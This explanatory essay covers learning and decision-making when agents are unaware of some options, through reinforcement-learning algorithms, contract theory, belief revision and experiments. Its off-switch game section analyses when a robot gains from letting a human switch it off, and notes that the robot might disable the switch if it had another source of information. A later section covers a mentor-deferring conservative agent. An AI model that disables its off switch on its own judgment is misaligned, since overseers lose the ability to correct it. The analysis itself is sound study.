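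The sum also determines how long learning takes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities that make the problem hard, such as the number of states, the number of actions and 1/δ. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2016), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state the exact condition for this. There must be constants m₁ > 0 and m₂ such that, for every T,

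D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … + D(1,T) ≥ m₁ ln T + m₂

If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), its sum over T explorations grows about as fast as ln T, and the agent needs 99 explorations to reduce the chance of missing the action to 1%. If D(1,t) is always 5%, the agent needs 90. If the sum grew only as fast as ln(ln T + 1), the chance might fall only as fast as 1/(ln T + 1). The agent would then need about 8,100 explorations to reduce it to 10%, and about 10⁴³ to reduce it to 1%.

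These results assume that extra missing actions never make the search harder. Halpern and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, in which D(j,t) = 1/(t+j). The sum of D(1,t) is still infinite, but the chance of finding nothing in T explorations is now j/(T+j). If the agent knows that at most 10 actions are missing, 990 explorations will find one with a probability of at least 99%. Without a known limit, it can never safely stop. After any number of failed explorations, there may be nine times as many missing actions as explorations, which would have made the chance of finding nothing 90%, and one of those actions could be worth ten times as much as the best one the agent knows.

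### How URMAX works

For cases in which the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues provide an algorithm called URMAX. It extends RMAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002 for agents that know all their actions. RMAX is optimistic, in that it treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as though it earned the highest possible reward. An agent that follows it either does nearly as well as it can or learns about an action it doesn't yet understand. URMAX treats exploring in the same way:

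1. Guess the number of states N, the number of actions, the highest reward, and how long a good policy needs before its average reward settles down.
2. Build a model in which every action the agent hasn't tried often enough, including exploring, earns the highest reward.
3. Follow the best policy in that model. Once the agent has tried an ordinary action K₁ times in a state, replace the optimistic guess with the results it observed.
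4. Once the agent has explored a state K₀ times, set the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so that it stops.
5. If the agent finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than it guessed, start again with higher guesses.
6. Otherwise, follow the resulting policy for long enough that the next round of learning won't drag down the average. Then raise every guess by one and return to step 2.

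K₀ is the smallest number of explorations for which the sum of D(1,t) reaches ln(4N/δ). With one state and a δ of 4%, this target is ln 100, or about 4.6. K₀ is then 93 if D(1,t) is always 5%, and 152 if D(1,t) = 1/(t+1). If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², the sum never reaches the target, so K₀ doesn't exist. K₀ explorations only make it likely that the agent will find one missing action, so the agent presumably has to restart its count after each discovery, although the description of the algorithm leaves this out.

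URMAX doesn't require the agent to know how many actions there are, but the agent must know D(1,t) for every t. The agent can't establish from a finite run of failures that the sum of these values is infinite, because that depends on explorations it hasn't made yet.

The guarantee is about long-run average reward, so it also doesn't account for the value of time. In the earlier waiting problem, Hal gave up after two periods without a discovery because he discounted later payoffs. An agent running URMAX would be willing to search 152 times for the same phone.

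Optimism can be dangerous too, because the agent will try actions that might destroy it. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because Halpern and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If one of the states is a wrecked state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave, every policy scores zero, so even an agent that wrecks itself counts as near-optimal.

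### A robot that learns to walk

Rong and colleagues tested URMAX on a simulation of DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, 5 metres away, and its reward was the distance it gained. Each action was a sequence of four postures lasting about half a second in total. With two possible positions for each of six leg joints, there are 2²⁴ sequences, and with three positions there are 3²⁴. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. The researchers treated the robot as unaware of a useful action until it had identified the action as useful.

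In two conditions, the robot tested sequences at random. In a third, a human expert gave it hints in advance, such as the directions in which joints move when people walk, and the fact that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. This condition also allowed ten positions for the ankle joints.

| | Random search, two positions | Random search, three positions | Expert hints |
|---|---|---|---|
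| Potential actions | 17 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average reward (metres per action) | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.084 |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and in the best of them it walked backwards. The researchers compared URMAX with two simpler methods. When the robot performed random sequences for 24 hours, it never got further than 34 centimetres before falling. When it looked for useful actions and then repeated each one, it found one stable gait, with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second. Rong and colleagues report a speed of 0.084 metres per second for URMAX's best gait, but their table gives the same figure in metres per action, which would make the speed about twice as high. The best known speed for this robot is 0.341 metres per second.

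Each condition had only one 24-hour run, so luck may explain some of the differences. The paper also says that the robot found more useful actions when its joints had more positions, but in the two random searches it found 131 with fewer positions and 89 with more. We can't tell how much the hints helped, because the robot received them together with the finer ankle positions. Bad hints made it do worse than random search.

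The experiment shows that URMAX can organise a search through a very large set of actions. It tells us less about unawareness, because the robot's program could generate every sequence and the only uncertainty was which ones would work. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) uses the term "action discovery" similarly, for language-model agents with a huge number of tools. The agent chooses from a fixed, numbered list and has to find out which few entries matter. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the available actions change between episodes, but the agent sees them at the start of each one.

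### Estimating the chance of something new

Since URMAX takes D as given, an agent needs some other way to judge whether a search is likely to succeed. The statistician I. J. Good published one method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new by dividing the number of things seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

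Suppose Hal looks at the phones of 20 people. Nine have model x, six have y, three have w, and the other two each have a model that he sees only once. He should estimate a 2/20, or 10%, chance that the next person has a model he hasn't seen. To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 20 observations. Its model would be new to someone who had seen only the other 19 if Hal saw it exactly once, which is true of two of the 20.

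The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same source. If Hal looks only at phones that his employer hands out, he will learn little about what the shops sell. The method also requires a record of repeated sightings, which the explore action doesn't provide because it turns up only new actions. A small sample can also miss something rare. If 1% of people own z, there is an 82% chance that none of Hal's 20 people do.

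The method estimates ξ, the overall chance of a discovery on the next attempt, whereas D(1,t) is the chance given that exactly one action is missing. The guarantee for URMAX depends on how D(1,t) behaves over an endless search, which can't be determined from the counts.

They also can't show how good the new phone will be. The estimate would be 10% whether the models Hal hasn't seen were all worthless or all twice as good as x. To decide whether to wait, Hal also needs a rough idea of what a discovery would be worth. He could keep a separate record of how much he liked each model when he first saw it, but this would be an unreliable guide because phones that few people own may differ from the popular ones.

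### How learning stops too early

An agent may also stop learning because its choices never produce evidence that it is wrong. In the 2026 paper with the cobra bounty, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call a combination of beliefs and an action a steady state if the action is the best one under those beliefs, and nothing the agent observes after taking it changes them.

The tribe that performs a ritual to make the sun rise is in a steady state. Its members expect a payoff of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they don't. These payoffs are consistent with a sunrise worth 10 and a ritual that subtracts 1. If those are the values, the members would actually get 10 without the ritual, but they could discover this only by skipping it.

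The governor expects a payoff of −1 if he pays a bounty for cobras and −2 if he doesn't. He pays it and gets −5. None of his beliefs can explain this, so he has to revise them. In the model, he adopts the correct theory, cancels the bounty and settles into a steady state worth −2 per period. Like the tribe, he began with a mistaken theory, but it led him to take the action that exposed the mistake.

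Halpern and colleagues prove that if nothing is random and the agent could in principle come to accept the true account, its behaviour always reaches a steady state, though possibly a bad one like the tribe's. If outcomes are random, it may never settle. In their example, two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent is convinced that one of them succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%. Whenever it sticks with one action for long enough, it sees a 50% success rate, concludes that the other action must be the better one, and switches, so it keeps switching forever.

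They also define an introspective steady state for agents who believe that they may be surprised. Here the agent's observations must leave its discovery probabilities unchanged as well as its other beliefs. They don't apply this to the tribe, but we can do so with a β of 0.9. Performing the ritual every day is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Suppose the members think that skipping it once would reveal something unforeseeable with probability ξ, and that this discovery would be worth 100, which is the true value of a sunrise every day without the ritual. If there is no surprise, they expect a day without sun followed by a return to the ritual, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Skipping the ritual is therefore worth

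100ξ + 81(1 − ξ)

This is more than 90 only if ξ is above 9/19, or about 47%. If they think the chance is 20%, they will keep performing the ritual, and since they never skip it, they will never learn anything that could change that estimate. So people can suspect that their picture of the world is incomplete and still never test it.

The governor's suspicion would have to be even stronger to change what he does. Suppose he correctly values the surprise at −23, which is −5 now and −2 in every later period, and that one period without a surprise would convince him that none was coming. The bounty is then worth −10 − 13ξ, compared with −20 for doing nothing. Because he can cancel the bounty, he will try it unless ξ is above 77%.

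An agent running URMAX would soon skip the ritual, because it would treat skipping as the best possible action until it had tried it often enough. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, propose a less optimistic rule. When their agent reaches a state it was unaware of, it initially gives that state the average value of the states it knows. They prove that its total loss compared with the best policy then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for the best algorithms that face no unknown states. But the proof assumes that unknown states are very likely to be worth no more than the average known one, which would give an agent little reason to look for them. In their model, the set of actions is fixed and the agent comes across new states by accident.

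### Hearing about actions from an expert

An agent that can't find an action by itself may learn of it from someone else. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study a learner that starts out unaware of some actions and of some variables, meaning the features that distinguish one state from another. It can't take an action or observe a variable until it becomes aware of it. It has help from an expert who knows the whole problem and is always right, but who speaks only if the learner asks a question or is doing badly. There are three kinds of exchange:

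- If the learner's rewards fall too far short of the best possible, the expert tells it that a different action would have been better in the last step. The learner may never have heard of that action.
- The expert may recommend a over b on one occasion and b over a on another, when the two occasions looked the same to the learner. The learner then asks which variable differed between them, and the expert names one.
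- If the variables that the learner knows can't account for the rewards it has received, it asks for another variable that affects them.

When the learner notices such a conflict, it can conclude that it is missing a variable and ask about that variable without being able to name it. Hal could likewise know that there was a phone he was unaware of. But he might suspect this without any particular evidence, while the learner asks only when something it has seen or heard doesn't fit.

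Innes and Lascarides prove that the learner's average shortfall eventually drops to a level the expert tolerates, as long as every variable matters to the best policy. Their proof doesn't need a discovery probability, because the expert is certain to mention a missing action if the learner needs it and keeps doing badly.

Tests of the method used two simulated problems. In the first, which has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, a robot has to buy coffee and take it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. At first the robot knows only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. In 50 runs of 1,000 steps, it learned the best policy on average, and it did so faster than a version that threw away what it had learned whenever it discovered something new. The second problem, set in a factory, has 14 variables, 14 actions and about 774,000 combinations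 of state and action. The results were similar, though the expert's tolerance had more effect on how fast the learner improved.

When the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. The umbrella would have increased its reward only slightly, so the robot was already doing well enough that the expert said nothing. The robot couldn't ask about missing actions either, because both questions available to it were about variables.

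## Asking, being told, and revising a commitment

What an agent can learn by asking depends on the kind of question. A closed question, such as "x or y?", covers only options the agent already has in mind, so a direct answer can reduce her uncertainty but can't tell her about new options. The answer to an open question, such as "Is there anything else?", may name an option she was unaware of.

Either kind of question can be worthless where the other is valuable. In the example with two mobile networks, x and y were the only phones, so an open question would have gained Hal nothing. But someone who knew which network was coming could raise his expected value from 5 to 9 by answering "x or y?" In the example where z existed in only one of two states, y was better than x in both, so Hal didn't need to ask "x or y?" But if the states were equally likely, asking a shop assistant who knew every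 phone "Is there anything better?" would have been worth 0.5 to him, as much as waiting.

Clarification is usually faster than waiting, so Hal loses less to discounting. However, he needs somebody who knows the answer and is willing to give it. A plan can also replace a closed question more easily than an open one. Hal can tell Avril to ask which network is coming and to buy x or y accordingly, because he knows what the answers could be. He can't plan this way for an open question because he can't list the possible answers. He could tell her to buy whatever the assistant names, but that has the same drawback as following the magazine's ranking.

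A closed question can add options to the listener's list, as asking Hal "x, y or z?" would. This is why Piermont never mentions a phone when eliciting prices.

### Asking permission in the off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can ask a closed question. The robot is considering one action, worth U to a human. It aims to maximise her utility but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

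Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, she will allow the action only when U is 10, so waiting is worth 6. The robot's gain from waiting, k, is therefore 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, k is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Even if the robot were 99% sure that U was 10, waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting only 9.8, so it would have no reason to disable its off switch.

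This works only if the robot can learn something about U from the human's choice. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some average of acting and being off, which can't be more than the better of the two. If she makes the right choice with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 60%. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equally large, the robot should wait only if the human is more likely to be right than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

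They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

k = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she tends to overrule it when it is wrong, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

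A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain, but this could also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that encouraging it to wait reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge as a limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

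The robot in this game is fully aware of both of its options, and it would be willing to commit to the contingent plan "act if the human allows it, otherwise switch off". If the human knew of a much better action, she would have no way within the game to tell the robot about it.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that can hand its decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy that the designers know to be safe. The agent has a list of world-models, each predicting what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. To choose a policy, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold b, then looks for the policy with the best worst case among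 them.

Suppose an agent has three models, with probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them. A novel action is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. If b is 95%, the agent considers only the first two models, so the novel action's worst case is 0.8 and the agent takes it. If b is 98%, the agent also considers the third model, so the novel action's worst case is 0 and the agent prefers the familiar action.

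To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Their main safety result is that if b is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers couldn't have described in advance.

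The proof pairs the true world-model with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If b is high enough to keep the twin under consideration, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if no other action has a positive worst-case value, defers.

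The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − b) / (c × w)

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the twin's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 50% and c is one tenth, setting b at 95% guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a b of 99.95%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period in which only the mentor acts could make w much larger.

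These results assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy, and that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. A program must also be able to detect the event within the computing limits that define the agent's models. The results don't establish how long the agent will take to match the mentor, and the calculations are intractable for all but the simplest sets of models.

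The "unknown unknowns" of the title are unknown to the designers. The agent has considered the twin from the start, and its set of actions is fixed, so it is uncertain rather than unaware in the sense used here. Its caution therefore doesn't come from suspecting that its list of possible worlds is incomplete, and the proof fails if the true world isn't on that list.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. With a high enough b, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions. It can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time. But it would probably miss a valuable action that the mentor always avoids. An agent running URMAX would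 try that action, though it might also wreck itself.

### Why hearing of one option can make an agent less willing to commit

In the off-switch game, the robot and the human share a goal, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. People who ask for advice can't always assume that their adviser has no reason to mislead them. Piermont describes a case in which the better-informed party has a reason to keep quiet about an option that would benefit both sides.

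Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program over the summer. The best programming language depends on which of two equally likely states occurs, and neither of them will know the state until later. In Piermont's story the languages are C++, Java and Haskell, which we can match to x, y and z in his table of payoffs. Avril knows these three and a fourth, w, but Hal knows only x and y.

| | x | y | z | w |
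|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avril's payoff in state 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Avril's payoff in state 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Hal's payoff in state 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Hal's payoff in state 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

A contract names a language for each state and may include payments to Hal, measured in the same units. If Hal refuses it, he works on his own app and Avril gets nothing. At first he thinks his own app would be worth 3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and he accepts only contracts that give him at least that much in each state. If he hears of z or w, he raises these figures to 6 and 5.

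The 5 is what z would be worth to him in state 2. But z is worth only 2 in state 1, so its value can't explain why his demand there rises from 3 to 6. In the story, looking into Haskell would show Hal how little he knows about programming languages. He would then expect to discover other good ones, and would be more reluctant to commit.

Avril could offer him these contracts:

| Contract | Hal's payoffs in states 1 and 2 | Avril's payoffs in states 1 and 2 | Avril's average | Does Hal accept? |
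|---|---|---|---|---|
| x in state 1, y in state 2, plus 1 to Hal in state 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 | Yes |
| x in state 1, z in state 2, plus 3 to Hal in state 1 | 6 and 5 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| x in state 1, z in state 2, no payments | 3 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 | No |

The third contract would leave Hal as well off as the first in state 1 and better off in state 2, and Avril would gain too. But to offer it, she has to mention z, and he then wants 6 in state 1. Using z instead of y adds 3 to their combined payoff in state 2, but mentioning z raises Hal's demands by 3 in state 1 and by 1 in state 2, so Avril loses 0.5 on average. She therefore offers the first contract and conceals z. She would mention z only if doing so raised his demand in state 1 to less than 5.

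Hal would be right to hold out for 6 if he were likely to find w on his own, because w would be worth 6 to him in state 1. In Piermont's example, though, he learns only about the new languages named in the contract. If he refused the third contract, he would get 3 or 5, the same as it offered him, and Avril would get nothing.

A naively unaware Hal would accept it. If he heard of z, he would raise his demands only to the best he could do with x, y and z, which is 3 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Piermont proves more generally that if an agent accepts a contract that leaves out an option both sides would strictly prefer in the same states, the agent must be introspectively unaware. Avril may also conceal options from a naive Hal, but only when their interests conflict. For example, w is worth 6 to him and nothing to her in state 1. Telling him about it would raise his demand in that state to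 6 and cut her average payoff from 3 to 1.5.

An incomplete contract solves Avril's problem. She offers "x in state 1, and in state 2 we renegotiate", which Hal accepts because it gives him the 3 he wants in state 1. If state 2 occurs, she tells him about z. He now wants 5, which z gives him, so he accepts again. Avril gets 4 in either state. The delay helps because by the time Hal hears of z, state 1 is no longer possible, so his higher demand in that state doesn't matter.

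But Hal might wonder why she left state 2 blank. Piermont thinks he could reasonably conclude that she was hiding something, and the offer itself would then make him less willing to commit. Piermont leaves this problem to future work because Hal's suspicion and Avril's offer would depend on each other. We can still work out how much suspicion she could tolerate. If the blank led Hal to demand d in state 1 and he still demanded 5 in state 2, her average payoff would be (11 − d)/2, which is more than 3 only if d is below 5. If the blank alarmed Hal as much as hearing of z would, he would demand 6, and she would do better to offer a complete contract that mentions only x and y.

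Hal could ask Avril whether there is a better language, but she would gain by saying no. In other models of contracts, too, what people are told depends on who benefits from telling them. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) studies workers who may be unaware of some of their possible actions. If an employer tells them about these actions, they have more to choose from, but the employer then has to pay for incentives to make them choose well. Depending on what the workers would do by default, the employer may do better to leave the actions out of the contract. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Zhao) finds that investors who are less aware tend to let an expert choose from a larger set of projects, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware.

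In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2020) consider a buyer who is unaware of events that affect a supplier's costs. Some suppliers gain by telling her about these events before she offers a contract, while others don't. When a supplier tells her, she therefore learns about the events and also something about that supplier.

### Beliefs after the list has grown

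When Hal hears of a new possibility, he has to fit it into his beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only removes possibilities from a fixed list. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, working paper 2010, published 2013) proposes a rule for lists that grow. Hal scales down the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same factor to make room for the new one, so the ratio between any two old possibilities stays the same.

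Suppose Hal gives his town a 60% chance of getting a new mobile network and a 40% chance of keeping the old one. He then learns that it might instead get a satellite service, which he had never heard of, and he gives this a 30% chance. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, he divides the remaining 70% in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so the new network now has a 42% chance and the old one 28%. If he later rules out the satellite service, ordinary Bayesian updating returns the chances to 60% and 40%, which is why they call their rule reverse Bayesianism.

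His choice may change even though the ratio doesn't. With the same payoffs as before, he at first values x at 6 and y at 3.2. If he then learns that y would be worth 10 and x nothing with the satellite service, the value of x falls to 4.2 and that of y rises to 5.24, so he switches to y. Karni and Vierø require only that he would still prefer x if both phones were worth the same with that service.

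A new action, by contrast, splits every existing possibility, as a third medicine would have done for the patient. When Hal hears of phone z, "the new network comes" divides into "it comes and z works on it" and "it comes and z doesn't". As long as he doesn't reconsider anything he had ruled out, the divided possibilities still cover everything that could happen, so under this rule the new network keeps its 60% chance. He only has to decide how likely z is to work if the new network comes and if it doesn't.

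Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of links between actions and outcomes that people already knew. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but assigned zero probability to a link between them. Reverse Bayesianism allows that probability to rise above zero, which Bayes' rule does not.

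The rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, so Hal can't derive the 30% figure for the satellite service from the theory. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory is no better in this respect, since it doesn't explain where an agent's initial probabilities come from.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani and Steele and Stefánsson raise a more serious objection, that becoming aware of something can be evidence about the possibilities an agent already had in mind. For instance, Hal might hear of the satellite service from a salesman who is visiting every town whose old network is about to close. Hal then has good reason to lower the probability of the old network relative to the new one. A defender could split this into two steps, in which Hal first adds the satellite service without changing the ratio between the two networks' probabilities, then updates on the salesman's visit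 in the usual way.

This reply is less convincing when the ratio came from the shorter list of possibilities. Suppose Hal thinks his phone's fault lies in either the hardware or the software, and gives each a 50% chance only because he can't think of a reason to favour either. He then learns that the hardware has two parts that could fail. If he treats all three causes equally, the hardware's chance rises to two thirds. Reverse Bayesianism would keep it at one half. The rule therefore works better for people whose old comparisons rested on evidence than for people who were just dividing probability equally among the possibilities they could name.

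Reverse Bayesianism can't explain Hal's reaction to the contract either. In the 2013 theory, agents don't allow for further discoveries, and their ranking of gambles over known outcomes never changes. Hal's demand in state 1 rises because hearing of z makes him expect more discoveries. To describe this, we need something like the discovery probability ξ and a rule for how one discovery changes it.

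### Keeping a commitment open to revision

Steele and Stefánsson accept that becoming aware of something can change an agent's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, which limits what she can put in a plan. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. Nobody considered the climate, because the effect of greenhouse gases became widely known only in the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the decision was arguably right, though the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. They could have agreed to review their energy policy every ten years without being able to specify in advance what would change their minds.

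If an agent may revise a commitment, however, other people may try to make her revise it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Mace, Clifton and Kollin examine this problem with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. The other driver can predict her policy perfectly. He will dare if her policy is to swerve when he dares, and swerve if her policy is to dare whatever he does. She should therefore commit to always daring, which gives her 0 instead of −1.

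It hasn't occurred to Alice that some drivers dare whatever she does. When she sees the other driver dare, which she had thought impossible, she realises that he may be one of these reckless drivers. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her commitment. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have given reckless drivers at the beginning, then follows the policy that would have been best under it.

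If the other driver has a 20% probability of being reckless, always daring would have been worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, while swerving whenever he dares would have been worth −1, so Alice swerves. If the probability is 5%, always daring would have been worth −0.5, so she keeps her commitment and crashes if he is reckless. She doesn't treat his daring as evidence about what kind of driver he is, as an ordinary Bayesian would, because then a predictor could always make her swerve by daring first.

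A predictor can still exploit Alice when the probability is 20%. He knows that if he dares, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Mace, Clifton and Kollin show that, in general, no agent can both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised probabilities. They think Alice should accept being exploited sometimes. By revising, she loses 1 against the predictor but saves 9 against a reckless driver, so she gains on average if more than 10% of drivers are reckless.

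This defence depends on the probability she settles on. Mace, Clifton and Kollin leave the choice of probabilities to a separate theory and don't require her to use reverse Bayesianism. If a predictor can influence her probabilities as well as make her aware of reckless drivers, he may persuade her to swerve even when such drivers are very rare.

In both Chicken and Avril's incomplete contract, the better-informed party chooses when the other becomes aware of something. Hal gains from the renegotiation, since he gets 5 in state 2 when the contract that concealed z would have given him 4. But Alice loses in Chicken, because the predictor wants her to swerve. Whether it is safe to leave a commitment open to revision therefore depends partly on who can prompt the revision and what they want.

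An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. Mace, Clifton and Kollin think she would need at least one of three reasons: that staying open-minded takes more computation, that it could lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or that others respond differently to agents who can't change their minds. The last reason applies in Chicken if a fixed policy is easier to predict, because Alice's commitment to daring works only if the other driver can see that she will keep it.

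## What people do in experiments

In Piermont's contract example, Hal hears of one new programming language and comes to expect further discoveries, so he demands more before he will commit. Some experimenters have looked for a similar reaction in people, but they measured how much risk participants took after a surprise, not how much participants would pay to delay committing. Others have studied people who pay to keep their options open, but those people already knew every option.

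### Taking risks after a surprise

Theories of growing awareness, including Karni and Vierø's, usually assume that becoming aware of new possibilities doesn't change a person's attitude to risk. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested this assumption on 437 people at the University of California, Davis, nearly all students.

Each participant chose 48 times between a lottery and a sure payment of $9 to $16.50, and was paid the result of one choice, picked at random. The first 16 choices and the last 16 involved the same lottery, which had five known prizes and was worth $13.39 on average. For the 16 choices in between, Ma and Schipper used a lottery with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25, and told five groups different things about it. The last column of the table shows how much each group's later valuation of the original lottery differed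 from the control group's.

| Group | Prizes listed at first | Other information | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | All five | How likely each prize is | – |
| Ambiguity | All five | Nothing on how likely $0 and $8 are | 18 cents (24) |
| Unaware | $14, $20, $25 | No mention of other prizes | 4 cents (26) |
| Aware, known number | $14, $20, $25 | Two more prizes are hidden | 32 cents (31) |
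| Aware, unknown number | $14, $20, $25 | Some prizes are hidden | 18 cents (23) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. This surprised Ma and Schipper, who had expected hidden prizes to affect later choices. But the estimates are so imprecise that an effect of 50 cents remains possible in every group. The paper also reports average valuations of about $7 for the groups, which is hard to reconcile with sure payments that started at $9. Many participants chose inconsistently, for instance by taking a sure payment and then refusing a larger one. Among the 138 who were consistent in both the first and last phases, only the ambiguity group's valuations changed significantly compared with the control group's, by about 49 cents.

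An earlier experiment, which inspired this one, found that people were more cautious after facing hidden outcomes. Ma and Schipper suggest that those participants may have suspected the later lotteries of hiding something too, because they first saw lotteries with seven outcomes, some of them hidden, and then lotteries with only two. Ma and Schipper avoided this by using five prizes throughout and telling participants that the last lottery was the same as the first. Their experiment is therefore a better test of whether attitudes to risk change. But their design also removed any reason to suspect a hidden prize in the last phase, and we would look for that suspicion in an introspectively unaware person.

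### Telling people that something is hidden

Piermont warns that a question can change what a person has in mind, and an experimenter's instructions can do the same. Ma and Schipper note that being told about hidden prizes is what separates the group that didn't know how many prizes were hidden from their unaware group.

Stating probabilities would also have revealed that some prizes were hidden, because the three listed prizes had a combined chance of only 68%. Ma and Schipper instead gave participants the prizes' relative likelihoods, for example that $14 was 12 times as likely as $25. From these, someone in the unaware group could work out an average of $17.32, although the true average was $13. If she cared only about the average, she would have preferred the lottery to every sure payment until it paid one of the hidden prizes, $0 or $8, and she saw a message about the surprise on her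 screen. The lottery pays a hidden prize in 32% of plays, so after five plays only about 14% of such people would still be unaware of any hidden prize.

Ma and Schipper argue that leaving something out is different from lying, since everything they told participants was true. They accept that the omission may make people mistrust instructions in later experiments, and they planned to exclude the unaware group from future ones.

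Experimenters who mention hidden prizes may also influence what people expect those prizes to be. In the instructions for the group that knew the number, Ma and Schipper used an example with listed prizes of $3 and $5.50 and a hidden prize of $8. They also placed the question marks for hidden prizes to the right of the listed prizes, which a reviewer warned might suggest larger amounts. The hidden prizes in the actual lottery were the two smallest, so some participants may have been too optimistic about them.

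A puzzle avoids some of these problems, because people can miss solutions even when they know all the rules. De Araujo (2020) used one in an experiment designed with Piermont and reported in *Essays on Labor and Behavioral Economics*. The 971 online participants had two minutes to search 12 cards for groups of three that fitted a pattern, and earned 10 cents for each group they found. The analysis covers the 890 who found at least one. On average, people found about four of the 28 groups.

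Participants who knew from the start that there were 28 overestimated the share they had found by about 13 percentage points. The other two groups, who learned the total only afterwards or not at all, overestimated their share by about 30 points. Everyone then received $1 and could bet any part of it on a 50% chance of tripling the stake. All three groups bet about 40% on average, so unawareness again had no overall effect.

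De Araujo did find a difference when the bet resembled the puzzle. For some participants, a coin toss decided the bet. For others, the computer drew a solution from a list, and they won if it was one of the half they had found. Among people who hadn't known the total, the average bet was 43% with the coin and 37% with the list. Among those who had known it, the averages were 41% and 39%.

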